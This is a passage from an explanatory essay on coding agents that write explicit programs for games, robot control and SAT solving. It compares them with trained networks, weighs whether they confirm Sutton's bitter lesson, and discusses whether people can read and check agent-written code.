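The programs beat the networks that learned by trial and error alone in every task except a battle of eight marines against nine, where the programs won 85% of games and the network won 95%. The researchers also trained a more sophisticated network that learns to predict what the game will do next. It beat the programs in four tasks: the marine battle, one coordination exercise and both versions of the walker.

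Some of the programs' wins depend heavily on which network they were compared with. In a StarCraft battle called "corridor", the simpler network never won a game. But one of the three predictive networks reached an 80% win rate there after about 2 million steps, just before training ended, so a longer run might have changed the result. In the MiniGrid puzzles, the simpler network chose each move from its current view, while the programs could store what they had already seen. Beating a network also doesn't always mean that a program could do the task. With obstacles in its way, the walker scored −13 under the programs and −96 under the network, while the programs averaged 296 on flat ground.

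The number of steps saved also varied. This table shows the average number of steps each method needed to reach a set score, using the faster of the two kinds of network.

| Task | Agent-written program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Memory puzzle | 1,221 | never reached it |
| Three stalkers against five zealots (StarCraft) | 19,409 | 1,617,569 |
| Lunar lander, no wind | 20,316 | 1,100,000 |
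| Eight marines against nine (StarCraft) | 27,413 (two of three runs) | 320,452 |
| Walker on flat ground | 529,773 | 633,333 |

Codex could work out much of the memory puzzle by reading about it. But the walker's physics code doesn't include a method for walking, so Codex had to find one over hundreds of thousands of steps, making adjustments when the walker fell.

The programs depended much less on frequent rewards than the networks did. In one test, Zhang and colleagues removed the small rewards for partial progress and left only the reward for the final result. The simpler networks then failed every time in four StarCraft battles and the key-and-door puzzle. New programs that Codex wrote under the same conditions succeeded at least 99% of the time in four of these five tasks, but their win rate in the fifth, the marine battle, fell to 56%. With only the final reward, a network has to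 succeed by chance before it has anything to learn from, whereas Codex could find out what counted as success by reading the code.

### When the agent had only recordings

Codex did worse at physical control when it had only recordings of earlier play and couldn't test its programs. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is expert play, its programs averaged 59.9 at running and walking, against 80.6 for the best trained method. With a robot hand, they averaged 17.4, against 34.8 for a network trained only to imitate the recordings.

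The programs came close to the best networks when about half of the recordings showed expert play. They did badly when the recordings came from a network that was still learning and so mixed good and bad moves. On a one-legged hopper, the programs scored 25.5 with such recordings, while the best trained method scored 95.0.

Codex couldn't measure how far one of its walking programs would walk, so it measured how closely the program's actions matched the recorded ones, giving the most weight to moments that had led to good results. At those moments, its chosen method had 15% less error than a simpler one. But the finished program scored 3.7 out of 100, and in at least 67 of 100 test games the robot ended up behind its starting point. Matching recorded actions is a poor test of walking, because a small error can put the body in a posture that the recordings don't cover, where the next action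 is likely to be worse.

Programs written from recordings did much better at finding a route or handling a known sequence of objects. They averaged 176.9 in mazes, compared with 62.0 for the best trained method, and 90.2 in a simulated kitchen, compared with 54.4. The maze programs plan a path and brake before each turn, a strategy that a person could describe in a sentence.

Some of these programs are less explicit than the landing-point rule for Breakout. One of the hopper programs computes its action from the most similar of 48,000 recorded situations. It contains no neural network, but its behavior comes mostly from the data. A second hopper program, which Codex wrote from the same recordings, selected its examples differently and scored 12.5, compared with 45.8 for the first.

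### How much the source code helped

Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 practice tasks without showing Codex the source code. Access to the code raised the average score in eight tasks, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. These scores come from the same 100-game checks that Codex used to pick its final version, which probably inflates the scores in both conditions a little. Even without the code, the programs beat the simpler networks in the same 15 tasks.

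Codex mostly managed without the source code, which weakens the objection to this approach that no such code exists for a real kitchen or road. It still needed a simulator where it could fail hundreds of times without consequences.

The code made a large difference in a few places. On flat ground, the walker's average score rose from 236 to 296, and the three runs became much more consistent. In the kitchen task with mostly incomplete recordings, the share of games in which the program finished all four jobs rose from 3% to 92%. The recordings showed when a reward arrived but not which object had triggered it, and the code supplied that information. Merler and colleagues found a similar pattern with robot arms. Access to the code hardly mattered for Astra on most of their tasks, but it raised Astra's success rate from 29% to 100% on a task involving a cramped cupboard and from 3% to 44% on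 a simple sweeping task.

### What the step counts leave out

Zhang and colleagues report the cost of Codex's computation separately, at list prices. With access to the source code, the average cost per task and run was about $1 for MiniGrid, $14 for the lander and walker, $17 for StarCraft and $26 for the coordination exercises. They don't report the cost of training the networks, so the study can't show which method was cheaper. As a rough comparison, the Pong network that Delfosse and colleagues trained took just under 11 hours on one consumer graphics card, which would cost about $5.50 at an illustrative 50 cents an hour. Codex may not have saved any money, even though it used far fewer simulated steps than network training did.

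GPT-6 Astra, the model Codex used, may also have learned about the tasks in training, since MiniGrid and the lunar lander are public software that people have discussed online for years. Hiding the source code from Codex during the test had little effect, which could mean that the code wasn't necessary or that the model had already learned part of it.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, looked into this by asking the models what they knew about the test kitchens. Their main test was a version of *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare orders together in an awkwardly laid-out kitchen. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens or describe what made them difficult, yet its programs beat every trained rival in all six when paired with partners from separate runs. Two Claude models could name all six but did not do consistently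 better than Astra. The agents' programs also worked well in two new kitchens that the researchers designed.

A model that cannot name a kitchen may still have learned something useful from pages about it, and the new kitchens belong to a familiar game. But other evidence also makes memory alone an unlikely explanation. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave four somewhat older models 128 practice games on each of 16 well-known tasks, then scored their programs on hidden cases. On a key-and-door puzzle, the programs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.99 and 0.98 out of 1, while those by MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0, the same as random play. All four models had presumably read about such a common puzzle, so reading about it was evidently not enough to produce a program that could solve it.

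The agent's general knowledge, such as what a door is or what braking does, is harder to discount. It makes the comparison unfair as a test of two ways of learning, but that doesn't matter to an employer who needs a working controller.

### Against human programmers

Each year, the organizers of the Tsinghua University Agent Competition invent a game and publish its rules, and contestants write programs to play it against each other. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published AAArena, a test built from 12 of these games and 1,920 archived human-written programs.

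The coding agent reads the rules and gets one human program, ranked 40th, as an example. It can play 128 test matches against opponents of its choice and watch the replays. It can also have up to 16 versions of its program rated against the whole archive, and only the best rating counts.

Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in six of the 12 games. None of the other six models did so in more than four, and none won a game that Opus 5.5 didn't. In the remaining games, Opus 5.5 finished between second and 15th, ahead of more than 90% of the archived programs.

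Agents seem to do better at games with shorter rules. An agent took first place in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents find it harder to turn complicated rules into a good strategy. However, the games with longer rules also drew more entries, with an average of 222 archived programs each compared with 98 for the others, so first place meant beating a larger field. Twelve games are too few to separate the two explanations.

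First place is also a little less impressive than it seems. The ranking depends on results against the whole archive, so a program can come first without beating the best human program head to head. The agents could test their programs against the same fixed opponents up to 16 times, while the human contestants faced rivals who kept improving. Nobody has tested the winning programs against opponents they hadn't already played.

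### Gains, setbacks and plateaus

Yang and colleagues closely examined 12 runs by GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which sponsored the work. The agent reached first place in four games. It improved overall in five others, though some of its changes made the program worse, and it stopped improving early in the remaining three.

In the game Dorado, players mine gold, hire heroes and attack each other's bases. GLM-5.3's first submitted program ranked 41st. Sending several heroes to the same mine brought in no extra gold, so the agent spread them out and had them keep track of when each mine was open, which raised the program to 14th. Spending the gold on upgrades for just two heroes raised it to third. A four-hero team and freer use of one special ability then dropped it to 46th and 43rd. The agent went back to its best version and eventually reached second.

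These setbacks did no lasting harm because the agent had saved the earlier versions and could measure each new one. A company that measured its programs only by customer complaints would have used the 46th-best one for a while.

More practice didn't reliably end a plateau. When the researchers tripled the budget for four games in which GLM-5.3 had fallen short, its best program improved from 26th to 19th in one and from ninth to sixth in another, but didn't improve in the other two. Letting the agent watch full replays, instead of telling it only whether it had won, helped more. In the three games tested, its programs ranked first instead of 11th, ninth instead of 22nd, and 15th instead of 23rd.

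Yang and colleagues also suggest that watching other players' matches can break a plateau. In the game Miracle, GLM-5.3 reached 15th place that way, compared with 26th from its own matches. But a run in the replay experiment that used only its own matches also reached 15th, so the gain may have been due to chance variation between runs.

The programs mostly use old techniques. By the researchers' automatic count, if-then rules and hand-weighted scoring make up 79% of the decision code in the best programs from all seven models. Only seven of the 84 programs devote more than a tenth of their decision code to looking ahead at possible moves.

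### When the view changes

Programs of this kind have a reputation for brittleness, which McCarthy criticized in expert systems. Zhang and colleagues tested for it by reducing the finished programs' field of view. They cut the player's normal view in MiniGrid from 7 by 7 cells to 5 by 5, and each unit's normal sight radius in StarCraft from 9 to 5.

They then let the agent revise the program once, giving it the old program, the simulator's source code and a description of the change. It couldn't run the game or its own program, so it had to fix the problem by reading. The table gives the percentage of games won or completed, averaged over three runs. The last column is for the simpler kind of network playing with the smaller view.

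| Task | Program, normal view | Same program, smaller view | Revised program, smaller view | Network, smaller view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Four rooms | 100 | 1 | 99 | 3 |
| Moving obstacles | 100 | 0 | 100 | 87 |
| Memory puzzle | 100 | 0 | 100 | 49 |
| Three stalkers against five zealots | 100 | 93 | 96 | 84 |
| Mixed armies, eight against nine | 100 | 6 | 34 | 31 |
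| Eight marines against nine | 85 | 4 | 2 | 95 |

The MiniGrid collapse has a trivial cause. The program receives its view as one long list, row by row. If each cell took up one place in the list, the first cell of the third row would be number 15 in a window seven cells wide, but number 11 in a window five cells wide. The old program still looked in the old places, so it read the wrong values. It failed just as badly when the researchers showed it the entire grid, which gave it more information but in a different arrangement. One revision fixed that failure too.

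The networks in the last column seem to have been trained separately for each view, since a network with a fixed number of inputs can't accept a list of a different length. Their results therefore show what millions of steps of retraining can achieve, not how robust the networks are, while the programs' results come from one careful reading.

The marine battle is a more serious failure. The format of the list didn't change there, so the old program ran normally, but it lost, and the revision didn't help. A good strategy existed, since the network won 95% of games with the same short sight. At a sight radius of 5, a marine can shoot slightly farther than it can see. The marine program that Zhang and colleagues printed ignores enemies it can't see, even when its list of allowed actions shows that one is in range, which may be part of the reason it failed.

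Revising a program without testing it also made performance worse. With a longer sight radius of 15, the old marine program won 98% of its games, more than it had with the normal view. After the agent revised it for the new radius, it won 71%.

Changing the size of the armies produced similar results. The marine program couldn't run with a different number of units. After one revision it ran, and it won 94% of games with 10 marines against 11, but only 14% with 5 against 6 and none with 27 against 30. Its tactics for eight marines didn't suit much larger or smaller groups.

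Some programs lose less performance when conditions change. Garnier and colleagues took a program for controlling heat in a fluid and tested it, unchanged, in a case where the heat drove the fluid about five times as hard. It scored 0.50, and the agent raised the score to 0.69 with further work.

### A new partner

The programs coped better than networks with a change of partner. Networks that train together tend to settle on arbitrary habits, such as which one fetches the plates. In one *Overcooked* kitchen, such pairs averaged 172 points, but pairs from separate training runs averaged 36, according to earlier results that Chirra and colleagues cite. In their own tests, Astra's programs scored 198 with a copy of themselves and 191 with a partner from another run. Separate runs of one model may choose the same obvious habits, but programs by different models also worked together fairly well.

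In the card game Hanabi, whether trained networks or agent-written programs scored higher depended on their partners. Players cooperate by giving each other hints, and experienced players follow written conventions about what the hints mean. The best networks scored over 24 out of 25 with partners like themselves, while the agents' programs scored about 20 to 22. With a bot that follows the human conventions, however, the networks scored less than 6, while programs by Claude Fable 5.1, which had read the conventions, scored 20.

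Chirra and colleagues then combined the two approaches by training a network to play well with itself, with a penalty whenever its choices strayed from those of an agent-written program. The network scored 24.3 with itself and about 22 with the bot. It got its conventions from the program and learned through training to keep track of a long game, a skill the programs lacked.

### Robust or cheap to repair

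A robust system keeps working without repair when conditions change. The MiniGrid programs were not at all robust, but they were quick and cheap to repair when they failed. That is good enough for many jobs, and it is a real improvement on XCON, whose repairs kept a team of engineers busy for years.

Whether it is good enough depends on the full cost of a change:

harm before anyone notices + harm during the repair + price of the repair

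Coding agents make repairs cheaper and faster, but they do much less to reduce the harm done before anyone notices the fault, which can easily be the largest part of the overall loss.

Suppose a program checks 1,000 orders in an eight-hour day, each mistake costs $5, and a supplier changes its order form. If the program then gets every order wrong, the staff will probably notice within an hour, after about 125 mistakes and $625 of damage. If it gets only one order in a hundred wrong, the staff may not notice for half a year. Ten mistakes a day over 125 working days would cost $6,250, ten times as much as the total failure.

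A program can easily detect some changes. One line of code could have checked that the MiniGrid view had the expected number of cells and stopped the program if it didn't. A similar check would not have caught the shorter sight radius in StarCraft, because the list had the same length and an enemy out of sight looks the same as no enemy. Cholera caused the same problem for MYCIN, because the name was familiar but the rules didn't cover the situation.

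A repair also needs the right information. The agent that fixed the MiniGrid programs knew exactly what had changed and had the simulator's source code. When a warehouse robot starts dropping boxes, somebody first has to work out whether the cause is a worn gripper, a new kind of cardboard or the lighting. A revision can also make a program worse, so somebody should test it before use, which takes time and a realistic test environment.

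If a program gives a patient the wrong dose or steers a car off the road, fixing the code in five minutes helps only the next patient or driver. An opponent can also choose when a system fails. A thief who finds an input that a bank's fraud rules don't cover might use it a thousand times in one night. In such cases the system must either be robust or have a safe way to stop. Stopping is easier for a warehouse arm, which can freeze and wait for an engineer, than for a car on a motorway, which can't safely stop in its lane.

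## Whether AI-built specialist systems confirm or reverse the bitter lesson

A coding agent can repair a program quickly when an automatic test shows whether the repair worked. A language model can also use this kind of test to search for programs better than any that people have written. Since 2023, such searches have produced some excellent specialist algorithms, which seem to count both for and against the bitter lesson. Large trained networks wrote them, but they are explicit code, which was supposed to lose to learned systems.

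### Searching over programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, was an early success in 2023. One of its tasks was to pack items of different sizes into as few boxes as possible, choosing a box for each item as it arrives. People supplied a simple program for choosing boxes and an evaluator, which runs any such program on sample items and counts the boxes it uses. FunSearch then repeated four steps:

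1. Show a language model a few of the best programs so far.
2. Have the model write a new one.
3. Run the new program and score it.
4. Store it with its score if it works.

A common rule of thumb is to put each item in the fullest box that still has room for it. Suppose one box has 4 units of space left, another has 7, and the next item takes up 3. Under the common rule, the item goes in the first box and leaves a gap of 1, which is probably too small for any later item. FunSearch found rules that use the fullest box only if the item almost exactly fills it. Under such a rule, the item might go in the second box, leaving 4 useful units in each. FunSearch also improved a record in pure mathematics by finding 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The previous best was 496.

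Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a successor that can work on much longer programs. It uses a fast language model to try many ideas and a stronger one for more careful suggestions. One program it wrote helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers. By May 2025 that program had been running for over a year, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise be wasted.

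AlphaEvolve also found a faster way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers, an operation that computers repeat constantly. The school method takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies 4-by-4 grids with 7 × 7 = 49, and AlphaEvolve's method needs 48. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%.

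Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source one matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

The loop still depends on people. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says that the user typically provides the evaluator. Google DeepMind took only hours to set up most of its mathematics problems, which have a clear measure of success. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. Much of their engineering work shifted from writing the algorithm to specifying what a good one would do.

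### Agents that rewrite whole solvers

A harder test is to improve a large program that experts have refined for decades, such as a SAT solver. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)" is true if A and C are true and B is false. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations of values, so a solver needs good rules of thumb for which variable to guess next and when to give up on a line of guesses.

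Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, gave agents five solvers from the 2024 edition of the annual SAT Competition. One Claude model planned changes and another edited the code, which was tens of thousands of lines long. Each new version then ran on the 2024 contest problems, using 800 processors. Software could check a solution by plugging in the values the solver found for the variables, and a solver that concluded no solution existed had to produce a proof for a separate program to check.

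Over about 70 rounds, 11 versions crashed on some problems, four failed the checks on their answers, and nine were much slower. The system caught and discarded all of them. Most of the easy gains came in the first ten rounds, and around round 50 the solvers overtook the 2025 contest winner on the 2024 problems.

The more important test used the 2025 problems, which had played no part in the search. On the same researchers' computers, the best agent-written solver solved 347 of them, the contest winner 334, and the runner-up 331. Yu and colleagues call the winner human-designed, but its developers titled their description *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution and Large Language Model Collaboration*. Language models therefore contributed to both solvers, which also both started from code that people had written.

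The SAT Competition now has separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, according to its *Competition Tracks*. Explicit search still wins this contest, whether people or AI write the solver. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 main-track winner combined Kissat, an established solver, with Satsuma, a tool for exploiting symmetry. If a delivery company has two identical trucks, for instance, swapping their routes changes nothing, so a solver needs to consider only one of the two arrangements.

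### Narrow networks get cheaper too

AI engineers can also improve specialist systems that consist of learned weights. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) gives several examples. One is a network that proposes how much power each generator on an electricity grid should supply. A proposal is feasible if it meets demand without exceeding physical limits, such as the capacity of a power line. AlphaEvolve raised the share of cases in which the network made a feasible proposal from 14% to over 88%, which reduced the need for corrections afterward. Its changes to another network, which corrects errors in DNA sequencing, cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

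These gains are substantial, but Google chose the examples, and it sells the product. It has offered AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers generally since July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, one of its product managers. The examples don't compare the improved networks with explicit programs for the same jobs, so they can't show which kind of specialized system benefits more from cheap labor. They do show that specialized AI could return without becoming easier to read. A power company might replace a general model with a narrow network that its engineers still couldn't check line by line.

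### Whether code has beaten scale

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of relying on neural networks alone, thinks the history is turning in favor of explicit code. He advocates neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. His case in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* is based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose source code had leaked. He found a 3,167-line file at its center, consisting largely of if-then rules with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, and he counts AlphaEvolve as neurosymbolic too.

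The leaked file shows what Claude Code contains, but not why it works well. To find out, someone would have to run the same rules with a weaker model, and the same model with much simpler rules. Other experiments suggest that both the rules and the model matter. In Lou and colleagues' peg-jumping puzzle, code that checked a language model's moves made far more of them legal. In Merler and colleagues' robot tests, GPT-6 Astra's programs solved many more cases than those of the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

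The origin of the code also complicates Marcus's argument. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so a neural network may have written much of Claude Code's explicit part. And explicit code doesn't necessarily contain the sort of knowledge Sutton warned against, since it can implement search, which he counts among the general methods that win.

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes better evidence for explicit components, from work by the researcher Jiayuan Mao. Mao used a network to recognize objects in pictures and explicit code to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A network alone needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. The combined system needed a tenth as many, and with only 7,000 it still reached 92%. Needing so much less data is a big advantage where data is scarce. But the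 network alone also reached 99% once it had enough examples, as Sutton would expect.

### Whether learning has won again

The opposite view is that AI-built specialists confirm the bitter lesson. AlphaEvolve combines search and learning, the two methods that win in Sutton's account, and it gets better results from more computation. On this view, it would be odd to count its output as a defeat for learning, because learning helped produce it.

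Coppola makes this argument for formal grammars. He accepts Sutton's history but says that formal methods, which used to scale with the number of linguists, can now scale with computation. He envisions a language model turning sentences into logic, an inference program looking for inconsistencies, and the model revising its work, with no person involved. But a consistency check can't detect every error. MYCIN's advice on cholera, for example, was wrong even though it was consistent with all the program's rules.

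So much human knowledge goes into these solvers that their success is not purely a victory for computation. The language models learned from text and code that people wrote. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their solvers build on nearly three decades of work by other researchers. Yu and colleagues also wrote an initial set of rules for the agents, such as how to plan changes and check code. Agents without those rules consistently did worse, even when they could write their own.

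In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton himself calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, but he expects their dependence on human text to hold them back eventually. He says there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" in itself, but he objects to methods that improve only as fast as people can contribute to them.

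His co-founder Khurram Javed suggests a way to tell the difference. He asks who would generate AI companies' artificial training data if all their engineers went on vacation. If Google's engineers went on vacation, AlphaEvolve could keep improving the data center program, because the scoring is automatic. But nobody would choose the next problem or notice that the score had stopped measuring what Google cares about. By this standard, AlphaEvolve follows the bitter lesson within each problem but not from one problem to the next.

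Sutton has also been skeptical of adding explicit parts to AI. In November 2025 he told Nature, in the article that Scientific American republished, that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". It's unclear how far this applies to code that no person wrote by hand. In a May 2026 lecture, covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said that he wants to design a mind that "contains nothing specific to the world" and learns from experience while it is in use. A program for scheduling jobs in Google's data centers is nothing like that, but Google only wanted a better schedule, and a method that is wrong for designing a mind can still be right for scheduling.

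### Learning to build, code to run

A third position is that the bitter lesson applies to how people build AI systems but not to the finished systems. General learned models build the product, which is ordinary software. Software for Days' *Software is Mostly All You Need* calls this "Neural Networks at Buildtime, Software at Runtime". The distinction is useful, though the author runs a startup that sells such systems and the essay is partly a sales pitch.

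The essay separates judgment from execution. Judgment means recognizing things that nobody can define exactly, such as whether a customer's letter is asking for a refund or reporting fraud. Execution means applying rules that people can state, such as approving a refund if the purchase was less than 30 days ago and the package is unopened. In the essay's design, a network sorts the letters and code applies the refund rule.

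A language model needs to make some judgments only once. Suppose an agent has to press the login button on a supplier's website every morning. A language model could find the button each day. Or it could find the button once and write its location into a script, which then runs without the model until the supplier redesigns the page. When the script fails, the model finds the button again and updates the script.

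AlphaEvolve's data center program fits this pattern well, and Google DeepMind lists predictability and easier debugging among the advantages of its readable code. Stockfish fits less well, because nobody has managed to write rules that judge chess positions as well as its network does, so the engine still needs the network at run time. The third position therefore applies only to jobs in which code can replace a network's judgment.

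Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this range will shrink. In Sun's account, every computer model of the world leaves things out and explicit reasoning makes up for them, so a model that captures more needs less explicit reasoning. A traffic light, for example, reduces a complicated intersection to three colors because human drivers can't keep track of every car. Self-driving cars that shared their positions and plans could work out when it was safe to cross without a light.

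Sun expects the traffic light to remain, because pedestrians and the officials who regulate the cars would still need it. Explicit rules would move from inside AI systems to the boundary between those systems and people, as specifications, laws and explanations. The startup instead expects explicit code to keep performing the tasks.

Sun's principle describes perception well but seems to fail for SAT solving. A formula states the whole problem exactly, yet finding the answer can take hours of explicit reasoning, so the reasoning makes up for a shortage of computation rather than information. Sun could reply that a rich enough model might learn to guess the answer, as Stockfish's network learned to estimate the result of a search. That would help when the formula has a solution, because a guessed solution is easy to check. Showing that a formula has no solution still requires a proof, which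 for some formulas is very long.

The traffic example also leaves out how much computation each approach needs. A car that models the whole intersection does far more computation than one that checks for a green light. Engineers may keep a simple rule to save computation, even if no person ever needs to read it.

### A prediction that would separate the positions

Part of this dispute is about words. All sides can agree that a large network proposed the data center program, that a search selected it, and that the program now running is readable code. They can still disagree about whether to credit explicit AI, because of the code that runs, or learning, because of the process that built it. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told Nature that such arguments are a distraction and that she will use anything that makes her robots better.

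But the positions do differ about the future, and a test could compare them. Researchers could save an agent-written program that now does a job better than a general model. Each time a better general model came out, they could run it on the same job, without letting it write or run any code, and compare it with the saved program. The table shows what each position, in a strong form, should predict.

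| Position | Accuracy | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit specialists are better in themselves | The program stays ahead | The program stays ahead |
| General learning wins in the end | The model overtakes the program | The model becomes cheap enough that nobody minds the difference |
| Learning builds, code runs | The model may catch up | The program stays far enough ahead to be worth keeping |

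The table omits the weaker claim, that general models build the best specialists, because it is compatible with any of these outcomes. Someone who means only that by "the bitter lesson was right" does not disagree with the third position.

No one seems to have run this test over several generations of models, but there are some early results. In insurance, GPT-5.4 was as accurate on difficult cases as the rule-based system from Simpson and colleagues. This is evidence against explicit specialists having a lasting lead in accuracy. It doesn't count against the other two positions, since the rules were still cheaper and more repeatable.

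So far, the evidence from SAT solving points the other way. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) tests ways of splitting a hard formula into easier ones, for instance by making one copy in which a certain variable is true and another in which it is false. A good choice of variable makes both copies much easier to solve, while a bad one leaves both about as hard as the original. A small language model, with 4 billion weights, was trained to choose the splits. Given five tries at each of 100 hard problems, it solved 53, the same as the best explicit rule. Much larger frontier language models did worse. The training had raised the small model's total from 46 to 53.

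This result covers one step in one kind of problem, and stronger general models have come out since the paper appeared in May 2026. It does show that a specialist doesn't have to be explicit code to beat a general model. Coppola's experiment would also be worth repeating with a current model. If that model can produce a sentence's grammatical structure directly with few mistakes, his case for needing a grammar becomes much weaker.

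A specialist program's cost advantage may last longer than its accuracy advantage. In the earlier order-checking example, a frontier model cost 300 times as much per order as the program. Cheaper chips would reduce both costs proportionally, so only more efficient models could narrow that ratio. But the ratio matters less as prices fall. If the model's price dropped to a thousandth of a cent per order, a company with a million orders a year would pay $10 for the model, and maintaining a separate program would hardly be worth anyone's time.

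Comparing new models with a saved program also understates what specialist code can do, because a better model can write a better program, as GPT-6 Astra did in the robot tests. A second comparison should therefore let each new model write a new specialist program. If these programs improve as fast as the models' direct performance, explicit code could stay ahead indefinitely, even though each program eventually becomes obsolete.

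The test needs its ban on writing code, but the ban is unrealistic. Given a hard formula and access to a computer, a current model would probably install Kissat and run it. The general model would then get the answer by using a specialist solver, and Marcus and Sutton could each cite the result as support for his view. A company would still have to decide whether to keep the solver for next time or let the model find or write one again.

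## Whether people can read and check the programs AI systems write

Staff at a company that keeps an agent-written program can open and read its file, but how much this helps depends on what they need to do. They may only want to follow one line, such as a rule that rejects orders without a shipping address. To change the program safely, they need to understand how its lines work together. They may also want to predict what it will do with an order unlike any in its tests before they rely on it, or find a fault before a customer does. People call a program legible when it allows any of these tasks, but one can be easy and another very hard in the same program.

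### Reading a StarCraft program

Zhang and colleagues print several of their agent-written programs in full. One commands three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots, which fight at close range, against three Stalkers and six Zealots. In simplified form, this is the rule for when a Stalker retreats:

```
danger = distance to nearest visible enemy Zealot (9 if none)
retreat if danger < 2.8
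retreat if danger < 5.7 and last shot was under 4 steps ago
```

Each line is easy to follow, but the reasons for the numbers are harder to find. The game lets units shoot at targets up to 6 map units away, so 5.7 may be meant to keep a Stalker just within range, though that is only a guess. There is no obvious explanation for 2.8.

Each Zealot goes after the enemy Stalker with the lowest score:

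score = 0.2 × health + 0.1 × shields + 2 × distance / 9

Health and shields run from 0 to 1, and distance is in map units. An undamaged Stalker scores 0.3 more than one that is nearly dead, and an extra 1.35 map units of distance also adds 0.3. A Zealot will therefore go up to 1.35 units farther to attack a nearly dead enemy instead of an undamaged one. A reader can work this out from the formula, but can't tell from the program why 1.35 is better than 1 or 3.

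Understanding the whole program takes more work. It is nearly 200 lines long and includes branches for three other battles. One of its rules makes injured marines retreat, although this battle has no marines. Another makes the Zealots walk one way for six steps and another way for the next eight, even if an enemy is next to them. That looks like a mistake, but the programs for this battle won every game in the standard test, so the rule evidently does no harm from these starting positions.

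The code is also only of limited help in predicting what happens in new conditions. In the test with a sight radius of 5, a reader could have predicted that a Stalker would ignore a Zealot 5.5 units away, because `danger` would be 9, but it would have been much harder to predict that the program would lose nearly every battle.

A maze program from the same study is more predictable. It sets a target speed that falls as the player nears the goal, then pushes the player toward that speed, so it should brake if the player drifts away from the goal. The researchers checked recorded situations in which the player was drifting away, and the program pushed against the drift in 99.87% of them. The reasons for some of the program's numbers are also documented. The agent had estimated from the recordings that slowing from a speed of 5 to 0.25 takes about 20 steps and 0.48 units of distance, so it made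 the program start braking early. Physics can justify numbers like these in a maze, but not in a battle between Stalkers and Zealots.

### No network, and still unreadable

Some of the study's programs for running and walking use kernel regression, a method that averages recorded actions and gives more weight to situations that resemble the current one. Suppose two recorded situations are close to the current one. The first has a similarity of 0.9 and an action of 0.5, and the second has a similarity of 0.3 and an action of −0.1. The program's action is

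(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.1)) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.35

The formula is short, but the recordings it uses may be large. The hopper program, which uses a variant of this method, has 48,000 recorded situations. Each situation takes 11 numbers and its action takes three, for a total of 672,000 numbers, about as many as the weights in the 2013 Atari network.

The recordings do have one advantage over weights, because an engineer can list the ones that most affected a particular decision. If the robot fell, the list might include a recording of another robot falling. This explains one decision after the fact, but the engineer can't use it to predict what the robot will do next.

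### What the names refer to

The StarCraft program collects enemy Zealots in a list called `melee`, a word for close combat. It identifies a Zealot by checking whether the seventh number in an enemy's description is above 0.5. If a game update moved that number to another position, the list could fill up with Stalkers, which attack from a distance, and would still be called `melee`.

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth argues that such names can make a system seem easier to understand than it is. His example is a diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a sidewalk wet and therefore slippery. The calculations don't use the words, so the same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, which affect sleep and, through it, the next day's work. If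 the labels were random strings, a reader would learn very little from the diagram.

Wentworth argues that interpreting a system mainly means finding out what its internal quantities correspond to in the world. Someone who finds a variable called "tree" has to check whether it tracks trees, just as a researcher would with a unit in a neural network. The name can even do harm, because readers may think they already know what the variable tracks. In later discussion, he extended the argument to large programs written by people, in which variables often stop matching their names and cause ordinary bugs.

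One reply to Wentworth's post is that size matters as well as names. An explicit model that needs five unlabeled numbers is easier to understand than a network that needs 5,000 for the same job, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is understandable. Another reply is that structure helps even without names. A reader who knows that a program searches a list and picks the lowest score has learned something useful before finding out what the list contains. Participants also pointed to game engines and Pixar's rendering software, which are too complicated for any one person to understand fully but still much easier to understand than a trained network. But people designed the parts of those systems for known purposes, and agents may not organize their code as carefully.

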